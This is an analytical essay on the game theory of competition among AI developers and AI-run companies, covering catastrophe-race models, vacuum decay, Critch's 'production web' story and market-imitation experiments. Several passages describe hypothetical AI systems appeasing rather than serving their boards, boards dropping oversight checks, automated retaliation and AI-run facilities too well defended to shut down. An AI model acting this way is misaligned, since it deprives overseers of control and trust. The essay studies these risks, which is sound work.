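So A surrenders. Nobody takes a risk and the prize is safe, but A gets none of it. The outcome is still efficient, because B gets the best possible result and any change would make B worse off.

A has the same button as B, so A could copy B's strategy, but A does better by surrendering. In a unit-sum game this couldn't happen, because A would have no reason to prefer B's victory to a disaster in which A gets the same share.

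The outcome depends heavily on how much each player values the other's victory. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, A would press instead of surrendering. A would then have a 60% chance of winning, with a 40% chance that nobody won. If we count the prize as 1, the expected total would fall from 1 to 0.6, all of it going to A. A's concern for the common outcome therefore preserves the total but reduces A's share.

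| Version of the game | What happens | Chance that somebody wins | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's original | A surrenders | 100% | 0% |
| A values B's victory below 1.8 | A presses | 60% | 60% |
| B values A's victory above 0.6 | Both pass | 100% | 50% |
| Original values, but B moves first | B presses | 60% | 0% |

The third version is the most encouraging. B would pass instead of pressing if it valued A's victory at just over a fifth of its own, even if A cares more about B's victory than B does about A's. A can then safely pass too, so both players have an even chance and neither risks a disaster.

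The last version is the worst for A, who loses the share and can't protect the total either. If B passed, A would pass too, and B would have only a 50% chance of winning, so B prefers the 60% chance that comes with the button. Both players would be better off if A could surrender in advance, but A would no longer want to surrender once B had passed, so B has no reason to believe A's promise.

### When giving up doesn't help

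Surrender protects the total in Dai's game because it ends the game. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies rivals who don't have this option. Each decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky new technology. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger, but if anyone goes past some unknown limit, everybody suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize under Tullock's formula, which also governed the galaxy contest.

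A player's expected payoff is

U = (1 − F) × s × π − F

F is the probability of a catastrophe, which depends only on the player who goes furthest, and s is a player's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Winning is worth π, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1.

Polborn proves that if the players don't randomise, they all loosen their restrictions equally in equilibrium, even if some care much less about winning than others. Anyone more careful than the most reckless player can become stronger without adding to the danger, because the danger depends only on the most reckless player. The player who cares most about winning therefore determines alone which levels of risk are possible in equilibrium.

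In this model the cautious players do copy, and copying protects their share, since everyone has the same chance of winning. But they lose safety, which is the reverse of Dai's game, where the cautious player kept the total and lost the share.

In Polborn's example, the danger grows in proportion to how far the players loosen their restrictions. With N players and a contest of decisiveness m, the odds of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium are mπ(N − 1)/(N(N + π)) to 1. The following probabilities assume that π is 0.1, so a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

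| Number of players | Risk of catastrophe if m is 3 | Risk of catastrophe if m is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 2.9% |

With two players and an m of 3, each has a 46.7% chance of winning, which adds 0.047 to its expected payoff, and a 6.7% chance of dying in a catastrophe, which subtracts 0.067. Both would be better off if they were certain to lose but there were no risk of catastrophe. Neither can bring that about by dropping out, because the other player's technology would be just as dangerous as before.

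More competitors make the race safer, because with many rivals a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is about as bad for each player as before. The race is most dangerous with two competitors, as long as the benefit of winning is no greater than the harm from a catastrophe. A single developer would be even safer than many competitors, because it would have nobody to beat.

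These figures are also the best the players can achieve without an agreement. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, since being careful is pointless if another player isn't. If the contest is decisive enough, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium, however little the players care about winning.

Polborn uses the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who heard in 1942 that a bomb might make the oceans explode. Compton's first reaction was that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending humanity, which means a π of zero in Polborn's model. He later decided to go ahead unless the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly below that. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was about whether the physicists' model was right.

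The proof depends on players being able to loosen their restrictions for free. If this cost money, players who cared much less about winning might stay behind, and a very decisive contest wouldn't necessarily end in complete recklessness. Players in the model also can't stop a reckless rival, whereas Christiano expects a large majority to do so.

### Does more danger bring more restraint?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a shared catastrophe, however terrible, wouldn't frighten rivals into holding back. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, and if it goes wrong, both suffer the same loss, whoever deployed it. The loss therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, so making it larger doesn't make waiting more attractive. Tan calls the conditions in which players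 deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows with the size of the catastrophe.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop their technology at each moment, while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is high, slowing down to the pace of safety research is an equilibrium and racing flat out is not. At intermediate levels of risk both are equilibria, and at low levels the firms race.

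The two results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about a player who holds back. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing, so waiting doesn't prevent the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees what the other is doing and can respond, so restraint by one firm can lead to restraint by the other. They find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, since a firm that starts racing can then build a larger lead before its rival notices.

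Even where restraint works, it may start late. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, safety research moves at half their top speed, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever they are ahead of safety research. By the paper's formulas, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together until that risk reaches 5% a year. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they also counted society's losses.

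Suspecting that a rival is reckless can be enough to cause disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop if the other did. Each firm notices the other's stop only after a delay and suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when neither firm is the crazy type. With somewhat more trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster.

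### Vacuum decay

Greenblatt named vacuum decay as an exception to his view that the long-run future is mostly unit-sum. One party might be able to inflict it on everyone else. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a large enough bubble of the lower-energy state would spread at nearly the speed of light and change the laws of physics inside it. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* contrasts this with disasters that leave behind rocks, gas and dust, from which new planets and perhaps life could form.

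Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, estimates that starting such a bubble might take only about 500 joules, the energy a 100-watt light bulb uses in five seconds. This assumes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, still holds at energies far beyond any that physicists have tested. Starting the bubble would still be hard, because about 1,000 Higgs bosons would have to overlap in a tiny region, and the chance of producing this by colliding a few particles is exponentially small. Strumia can only speculate about futuristic colliders that might do it.

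Experts disagree sharply about whether anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 20 physicists, who on average thought there was a 45.6% chance that the vacuum can decay. Asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay if so, 11 of the 20 answered 0%, while five answered 90% or more. These answers are too divided for an average to summarize them well, and the reported average of 18.8% is also hard to reconcile with them, since the five high answers alone would bring it to at least 22.5%.

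Some of those who answered 0% argued that nature would already have done it, given how hot the early universe was and how many violent collisions have happened since. *Destroying the universe* replies that natural collisions involve only a few particles at once, so they are almost no evidence of what carefully engineered collisions of many could do. It still considers a deliberate trigger unlikely, at about 25%, even for a civilization with a galaxy's resources.

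A small party could still meet a requirement on that scale. By Sandberg's figure, 10²² stars are within reach, so an owner of 1% would have as many stars as a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each. If vacuum decay is possible, that owner could make Christiano's threat against the whole reachable universe, and being able to make the same threat would not protect the owners of the other 99%.

They might instead try to stop anyone from becoming able to do it. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* suggests capping what any one actor may own below the amount needed to start such a catastrophe. If the threshold were one galaxy's worth of stars, nobody could own more than a hundred-billionth of the total, so the 99% side would have to break itself up too. The cap would also be useless if the obstacle were skill rather than resources, as Strumia's figure of 500 joules suggests.

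Having many small owners is also dangerous. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future* argues that with perhaps hundreds of thousands of independent actors in space, one will almost inevitably cause a galaxy-ending disaster unless very strong governance prevents it. If 100,000 actors each had a one in 100,000 chance of ever causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

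Vacuum decay might not destroy everything, because the expansion of the universe limits how far a bubble can reach. *Destroying the universe* includes a simple model in which colonists spread at the speed of light and some of them trigger decay in the galaxies they settle. Galaxies at the frontier can survive, because a bubble that starts behind them never catches up. But if the colonists travel more slowly and somebody triggers decay soon enough after settling, the bubbles overtake the frontier and almost nothing the colonists settled survives.

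## Companies run by aligned AI

Competition can also do damage when companies are only trying to keep up with one another and nobody threatens or gambles. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, published the best-known story of this kind in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He calls the companies in it the "production web".

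The story starts when technology firms sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction and utilities, come to trade mainly with each other and need nothing from outside their network. They replace their workers, who get generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Low prices make it hard to persuade a court that anyone is being harmed. Regulators can't keep track of what the companies do, and board members can't tell whether they are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them too much. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

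Critch tells the story three times, changing who does what. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose importance. The ending is the same each time because competitive pressure drives the process, no matter who carries out each step. He therefore doubts that aligning or shutting down any particular company would be enough. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person.

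In the comments, Critch described a company whose automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer of them, even if it warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but nobody manages to arrange it.

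### Which decision does the harm?

Christiano asked which decision by an aligned chief executive would cause the disaster. An aligned company would also automate, join the network and produce as efficiently as it could, but that doesn't determine what its owners do with the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned AI should work as hard to secure them as other machines work to secure electricity. If it saw a catastrophe coming, it could discuss this openly with the board.

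Christiano also noticed that the companies' true objectives in the story are opaque networks of parameters left over from early training. This sounded to him like simply saying the companies are misaligned. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, had the same reaction.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating a number close to 1 as 1 is dangerous because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. The arithmetic is right, but it only applies if small errors keep compounding, which Critch doesn't show. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is "a paradigm example of being misaligned".

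Another participant thought this disagreement might depend on how much work the check-ins take. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, a company that skipped it might start out only slightly misaligned. If a check-in took a large fraction of the effort needed to train the system, Christiano's description would fit better.

Critch also called the situation a tragedy of the commons, which suggests a more direct answer to Christiano's question. Suppose a hundred companies draw on the same aquifer. Each can gain 1 unit by overpumping, but this does 10 units of damage, spread evenly over the hundred boards. A chief executive that serves only its own board should overpump, because the board gains 1 and loses 0.1. It can explain this honestly, and the board should agree. But if all hundred companies overpump, each board gains 1 and loses 10.

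Each AI in this example is aligned with its own board, and every board's share stays the same. An AI that cared equally about all the boards wouldn't overpump, but "aligned" here means aligned with a single board. Christiano agreed with the general point that an aligned system "isn't automatically successful at bargaining". He and Critch disagreed mainly about how much harm bargaining failures would do if each AI were well aligned.

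### The cost of caring about people

Christiano thinks that preserving human values reduces efficiency so little that people who do it would hardly fall behind. He cited Shulman's argument about space settlement. He also estimated that if the average owner saved 99% of their income and you saved 95%, your share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

The loss is even smaller, about a third, if each owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income they save. This table shows the results for one small owner under that assumption, with the average savings rate held at 99%.

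| Owner's savings rate | Growth in the owner's wealth | Owner's share, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1.0% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

Christiano said that the global savings rate is only about 25%, while an organization that wanted only power might save nearly everything. If people kept saving 25%, they would lose almost all of their share but still be ten times richer than before. They could also save more as they got richer, since a comfortable life would take a shrinking part of their income. Christiano also pointed out that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

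The exception is anything whose supply can't grow with the economy, such as land. If everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on land, the owner in the last row ends up with a thousandth of the land they had before, even though they are ten times richer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people can't afford necessities even while the economy booms.

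Christiano thought competition would most obviously cause harm in other ways, through a space race with insecure property rights or war between blocs with different savings rates. War would cause much larger losses than saving slightly less. If these are the main dangers, he said, people should discuss the treaties that would prevent them. Critch shared both concerns and said that harm from competition was central to his own view.

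Critch disagreed that the advantage of ignoring human values would be tiny in the early stages. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture that cares only about power makes the whole culture more productive, and the other culture has to tolerate a similar group to keep up. Christiano asked why people who care only about power would outcompete those who care about human flourishing but invest just as much.

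Critch answered that groups with simple goals, such as maximizing production, can cooperate more easily with each other. Christiano replied that American manufacturers who shared their methods freely with Chinese ones would lose out to manufacturers who charged for them. Critch said that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. That seems true, but owners would also want an aligned company to make such a deal, so it doesn't explain why companies without human values would win.

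### Obedient agents, worse-off owners

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a mathematical theory that separates Christiano's concern from Critch's. In a delegation game, each person (a principal) leaves all decisions to one AI agent, and the agents play a game with each other. Four measures, each between 0 and 1, describe how well the delegation works.

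| Measure | When it equals 1 |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | The agent has exactly its principal's preferences |
| Individual capability | The agent always makes its best reply to the others |
| Collective alignment | All the agents have the same preferences |
| Collective capability | The agents together get the highest average payoff available to them |

Perfect scores on the two individual measures aren't enough. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a Prisoners' Dilemma in which the principals can lose almost everything. In the version below, two boards each decide whether to keep checking their AI. The first number in each cell is board A's payoff and the second is board B's.

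| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checks | 0.95, 0.95 | 0, 1 |
| A drops its checks | 1, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |

A board gains 0.05 if its company drops the checks, whatever the other company does. Two perfectly obedient AIs will therefore both drop them, and each board gets 0.05 instead of 0.95. Each board still has half of the total, but the total has fallen from 1.9 to 0.1.

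In this game, the temptation to drop checks is very small compared with the damage. A board that kept its checks when the other company dropped them would get 0 instead of 0.05, so copying the other company recovers only an eighteenth of what each board has lost. Nearly all of a board's loss comes from what the other company does. A board may therefore give up very little by being careful and still lose a great deal because others aren't, which is why Christiano's argument about small sacrifices doesn't fully answer Critch.

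Giving the agents similar preferences doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a sum of money. Both receive the lower sum, plus a small bonus for whoever named it and minus a small penalty for the other. Both want high sums, so their preferences are almost the same, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the only equilibrium, both name the lowest sum allowed. Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to show that nearly everything can still be lost when agents are almost perfectly aligned with each other and completely aligned with their principals.

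Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose on average, compared with the best they could have had. The limit adds together losses from misaligned agents, from agents' individual mistakes and from poor cooperation, plus a correction for agents who give the principals' interests the wrong weights. If the agents have exactly their principals' payoffs and make no individual mistakes, only one part is left:

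average loss ≤ (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)

CC is collective capability, w* is the highest possible average payoff, and w₀ is the average payoff in the worst equilibrium. For the two boards, w* is 0.95 and w₀ is 0.05, so each loses up to 0.9 if the AIs can't cooperate at all and up to 0.45 if CC is 0.5. In this special case the theorem does little more than restate the definition of collective capability, so it doesn't explain how to get AIs to cooperate.

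If the agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly capable, both individually and as a group, the outcome is efficient for the principals. But it may not maximize their total welfare, because the agents might favour some principals over others.

Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly generated games. They varied one of the four measures at a time, keeping the other three at 0.9, and the principals' average payoff rose with each. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games, which had only about ten outcomes each and so made coordination easy. The general pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, but the theoretical limits became less precise. In another test, alignment was much easier to estimate from observed behaviour than capability was. Because the games were random, the simulations are a check on the theory and provide little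 evidence of how often real companies would face such a dilemma.

The theory supports Critch to the extent that alignment and cooperation are separate problems. Any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed. This makes it possible, but not necessarily likely, that an AI good enough to run a company would be bad at making deals.

### Could the AI make the deal?

Kosoy thought aligned AI might solve the cooperation problem for us. If people know how to align an AI with one user, they can ask it to design a successor that cooperates well. Uncooperative AIs would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same.

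In the example of the two boards, an AI could rebuild itself to keep the checks only if the other AI had done the same. If the other hadn't, both would drop their checks and its board would get 0.05, as before. If the other had, its board would get 0.95. Rebuilding wouldn't leave its board worse off in the model, but each AI needs a reliable way to find out how the other works. Kosoy said these questions needed more research.

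Shulman argued that a few governments could stop a ruinous race even if company boards couldn't. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together had around 40% of the world economy by the figures he gave in 2021, and an even larger part of the AI and computing industries. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that an unregulated race was likely to kill them along with everyone else. There would be few enough parties to negotiate, and they could slow down and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. Shulman thought this would be more like avoiding nuclear war than agreeing on climate policy, because each leader's own life would be at stake.

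He acknowledged that the situation could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though they probably wouldn't.

Another participant replied with a scenario in which governments hand military decisions to AI systems that sincerely try to serve them but are bad at bargaining. The systems commit themselves to automatic retaliation, persuade their leaders that this is safe, and start a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that governments would give such incompetent systems irreversible control, since AI that powerful ought to be able to forecast the risk. The participant was less sure, because leaders might assume that a system better than them at most things was also better at bargaining.

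Critch was more pessimistic than Shulman. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures racing each other, gradually losing control of their technology, and ending in human extinction this century. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a single system taking over the world. According to a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, by 2024 he saw a further 50% chance that people would gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. These are personal judgments, and neither the story nor the theory of delegation games gives a way to calculate them.

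The disagreement affects research priorities. Critch thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good by working on bargaining and cooperation, while Christiano and Shulman expect more from making individual systems trustworthy.

### When each AI does its job

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues reached a conclusion close to Critch's, that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Workers receive around 60% of national income in the United States, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after them, much as governments that live on oil revenue can often ignore their citizens. This can happen while each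 AI "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence as their share of a growing total shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. They still consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct most of the world's resources to what they value. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls it a "Phase 2" problem, one that remains after people have solved alignment.

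One critic replied that shareholders and politicians wouldn't need to coordinate to keep control, because each has a selfish reason not to give it up. They could ask their AI whether a proposed change would leave them powerless, and reject it if so. The critic admitted that people seeking power might in principle damage each other so much that everyone ended up with almost nothing, but didn't see a plausible case for it. One of the paper's authors answered that the AIs would serve institutions rather than the people nominally in charge, and that those people often serve the institution too.

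A defender of the paper offered a simple model. Two teams of people and AIs compete, and only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other gives its AI the same goal but insists that people stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would survive, with no human in control. But the model assumes that even a tiny disadvantage is fatal. In Christiano's savings example, a small disadvantage reduces a group's share slowly, and the group still gets richer. So the model mainly applies to contests that eliminate the loser, as some wars do.

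Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds gradual disempowerment convincing only in versions where AI is misaligned or a few people take most of the power. He guesses that the other versions are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He points out that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since the AI might make better decisions than we would.

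If power becomes concentrated, humanity as a whole could keep its share while most people lose theirs. In the discussion of Davidson's post, one commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Another replied that such rules would restrict AIs at least as much, so they would mostly enrich those allowed to invest.

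Work from 2026 adds conditions but doesn't settle whether individual alignment is enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with autonomous AI. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even with people still involved. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will progress without interruption while people lose influence. The production web scenario makes the same assumption, since its companies keep expanding while the human economy around them fails.

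### Loss of share or loss of the total?

In Critch's original version, the production web story is mainly about a loss of share. Production grows, but people lose because less and less of the output is for them. They run out of resources that they need and machines don't, while the total resources the companies can use may even be rising. Christiano's list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail already includes institutions that pursue their own agendas, and the production web is an extreme case.

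The version with the frustrated boards is closer to stable shares of a falling total, at least at first. The companies match each other, so no board gains on the others, but all of them are less safe. The boards lose share once they can no longer restore the checks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so delegation they could still reverse doesn't count.

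If AI is perfectly aligned with its owners, only the waste in the aquifer and two-board examples is possible. That waste could be very large, but it seems less likely to continue until extinction, because the owners would still control their companies and would have strong reason to negotiate as water or oxygen ran short. Negotiation could still come too late if the damage was irreversible, or fail if one company held out.

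A useful test would be whether shareholders can still take money out of their company and spend it on something else, such as clean water. If they can, they have kept their share, and they need an agreement with the owners of other companies. If they can't, such an agreement won't help much, because the owners no longer control their companies.

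## Firms that copy their rivals: market experiments and the speed race in share trading

The boards that dropped their checks were invented, but economists have spent decades studying competitors who copy each other. Their research was about people and firms, not AI or strategy-stealing, but the firms they studied keep pace with each other almost perfectly, so the results are useful evidence about how copying can affect the total.

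### Why imitation drives the price down to cost

In a Cournot market, several firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as their combined output rises. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) modeled identical firms that, apart from occasional mistakes, copy whichever firm made the most profit in the last round. He proved that if mistakes are rare, the price will equal cost almost all the time in the long run, and the firms will make no profit.

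All the firms sell at the same price, so while that price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most. The others copy its output, and the price falls. If the price drops below cost, the largest producer loses the most, so the firms copy a smaller one and the price recovers.

Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 120 − Q, where Q is their combined output. The buyers' gain in this table is what they were willing to pay minus what they did pay.

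| What the firms do | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain | Firms and buyers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collude | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Play the usual equilibrium | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Imitate the more profitable firm | 60 | 0 | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

Imitation can get there from the equilibrium if one firm keeps raising its output. When that firm goes from 40 to 50, the price falls to 30. It then earns 1,500, less than before, but its rival earns only 1,200, so the rival copies it and both earn 1,000. If the first firm then goes up to 60, it earns 600 and its rival earns 500. The rival copies it again, and both earn nothing.

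A firm that copies its more profitable rival can't sustain a cut in output on its own. If one firm cut its output from 60 to 50, its profit would rise from zero to 500, but its rival, still producing 60, would earn 600. The first firm would then copy its rival and return to 60.

Each firm has half the market in every row of the table, so a firm that wanted only to keep its share would have no reason to prefer one row to another.

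The last two columns show that the buyers gain more than the firms lose. Society as a whole does best when the firms ruin themselves, so it would be hasty to call this waste. Economists usually leave the buyers out when judging how well the players in such a game do, and *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) notes that it leaves them out too. If AI-run companies competed like this for human customers, those customers might welcome it.

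In other contests there are no buyers to benefit. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the theorem to a wider class of games, including rent-seeking contests and the use of common resources. Suppose two villages fish in the same lake at no cost, and each boat catches 120 fish, less one for every boat on the lake. The arithmetic is the same as for the two firms. With 60 boats the villages catch 3,600 fish in total, but if each keeps copying the more successful village, they end up with 120 boats and no fish, and nobody else gets the 3,600 they lose.

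The theorem depends on the firms having identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that with even the slightest difference in costs, the firms spend some time at every outcome in which they all choose the same action. When the researchers tested this on people, however, a price equal to cost was still a good prediction.

### A rule that is hard to beat

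Imitation can be ruinous for everyone who uses it and still be very hard for a rival to exploit. In an earlier experiment, people played a Cournot duopoly against computers programmed with various rules. On average, people easily beat every program except one that imitated the more successful player.

This led to a theorem about repeated symmetric two-player games in *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010). One player, the imitator, copies the opponent's last action only if the opponent did strictly better in that round. The opponent knows exactly what the imitator will do, never makes a mistake, and tries to get as far ahead as possible.

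They proved that in a game with finitely many actions, the opponent's lead can grow without limit only if the game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, where each action loses to another. In many games, including every symmetric game with two actions, the lead never exceeds the most a player can get ahead in a single round.

Rock-paper-scissors is an exception because the imitator is always one round late. If the imitator plays rock, the opponent plays paper. The imitator then switches to paper and loses to scissors, and so on forever. Taylor's coalition would tie on average because it copies the rival's policy instead of the rival's last move, but the imitator needs less information, since it only has to see the last round.

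The theorem is about as close as economics comes to a guarantee that copying protects one's relative position, but it doesn't quite guarantee one's share. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, each gets nothing. If the imitator starts by swerving and the opponent goes straight, the opponent wins the first round by 4 to 1. The imitator then copies the opponent and goes straight too. If neither changes course again, both get nothing in every later round, and the totals stay at 4 and 1.

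Duersch and colleagues proved that the opponent's lead never exceeds 3 points. But if both players had kept swerving, they would each have had 30 points after ten rounds, instead of 4 for the opponent and 1 for the imitator. The imitator also lost share, with a fifth of all the points instead of half, because a 3-point gap is large when the total is only 5.

An opponent who wanted points rather than a lead would have swerved from the start, and the imitator would have done equally well.

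### What people do in the laboratory

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (*Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, 1997) tested imitation on 120 people in Berlin. In groups of four, participants played the managers of competing firms for 40 rounds and were paid according to their profits. The price was 100 minus the group's combined output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Combined output would have been 49.5 under full collusion, 79.2 in the Cournot equilibrium, and 99 if the price had equalled the unit cost.

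The groups differed in what they knew. Here are the averages for the last 20 rounds in three of the five versions, with the combined profit that four firms would make at that output.

| What participants knew | Combined output | Combined profit at that output |
|---|---|---|
| The market in detail, but only the total output of their rivals | 82.6 | 1,357 |
| The market in detail, and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 | 678 |
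| Roughly how the market worked, and each rival's output and profit | 96.4 | 248 |

Telling people how well each rival was doing cut this profit in half. People who could see their rivals' profits but knew nothing about the market produced 139 units on average and lost money in almost every round, though Huck and colleagues suspected that some of them had not understood the situation.

Most people who had the information to work out their own best reply moved at least part of the way towards it, and only 6 of the 24 people with full information showed a clear tendency to copy the most profitable firm. Nobody managed to collude. Occasionally someone cut output to about 12, the collusive level, but the others took advantage of this until that person gave up.

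The effect of copying depends on whom firms copy. *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans, 2002) compares three rules. If firms copy the most successful firm, prices end up equal to marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). If they follow the "exemplary" firm, whose output would be best for all of them if they all adopted it, they end up colluding. If they form expectations about their rivals and respond to those, they reach the usual equilibrium.

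Their groups of three played for 100 rounds. Under their price and cost formulas, each firm would earn about 844 per round under collusion, 729 in the usual equilibrium and 500 in the competitive outcome. Bigoni (2008) reports in *Information and Learning in Oligopoly* that groups that learned only their rivals' total output settled at the usual equilibrium, and that groups reached the competitive outcome fairly often only if they could see each rival's profit. But Arifovic, Diao and Hanaki (2023) note in *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot* that collusion was also much more common in the groups that could see rivals' profits.

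Other experiments found less imitation. Bigoni describes one by Bosch-Domènech and Vriend in which people did not imitate more when the market was harder to understand, and one by Rassenti and colleagues in which five firms with different costs never reached a stable pattern. In her own experiment, people chose which information to look at. They mostly tried to respond to what they expected their rivals to do, but those who looked at individual rivals tended to imitate the most successful one.

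### Copying as a way to cooperate

All these experiments may have been too short. Friedman and colleagues had 72 people play 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, with new partners after every 400 rounds. Participants saw everyone's output and profit but knew very little about how the market worked. This table shows the median profit per firm.

| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 rounds | 23.7 | 16.5 |
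| Last 400 rounds | 68.5 | 26.7 |
| If the price equals cost | 10 | 10 |
| In the usual equilibrium | 40 | 23.3 |
| If they collude fully | 69 | 49 |

In the first 50 rounds, people imitated the most profitable firm and profits were low, as in the earlier experiments. Then they began to cut their output. Pairs of firms ended up earning almost as much as they could have, and groups of three earned somewhat more than in the usual equilibrium.

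The firms still copied each other, but they now matched the average of what their rivals did, whether or not it was profitable, instead of imitating the most successful one. A firm that raised its output therefore gained only for the few seconds until the others matched it, and when a firm went back to a low output, the others followed it down. People also tended to repeat a change that had raised their profit and reverse one that had lowered it, so once they were moving together, they moved towards higher profits.

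The large side in the galaxy contest could not credibly threaten this. But over hundreds of quick rounds, a firm loses little by matching its rival, and the rival can see it happen. Even so, cooperation between pairs broke down in the last few rounds, when little time was left to retaliate.

Collusion also depends on there being few firms. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the experiment with a different demand curve and without changing partners. Three of the six pairs of firms sustained full collusion, and the other three settled near the usual equilibrium. None of the six groups of four colluded permanently. In the last 400 rounds, the average firm in a group of four earned 222, compared with 392 in the usual equilibrium and 613 under collusion.

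That is discouraging for a contest between Christiano's hundred equal parties, unless they can form coalitions or make enforceable agreements. The participants in these experiments couldn't do either, or even talk to each other.

### When AI sets the prices

When all competitors keep up with one another, by whatever method, the total they share can still be large or small. That applies to AI systems as well as to the students in these experiments. But the students had only a few seconds to think, so their results don't show how capable AI systems would compete. Christiano also doesn't have in mind a rule like "imitate whoever is ahead". An AI that cared about its owner's profits would notice them falling, as the students eventually did.

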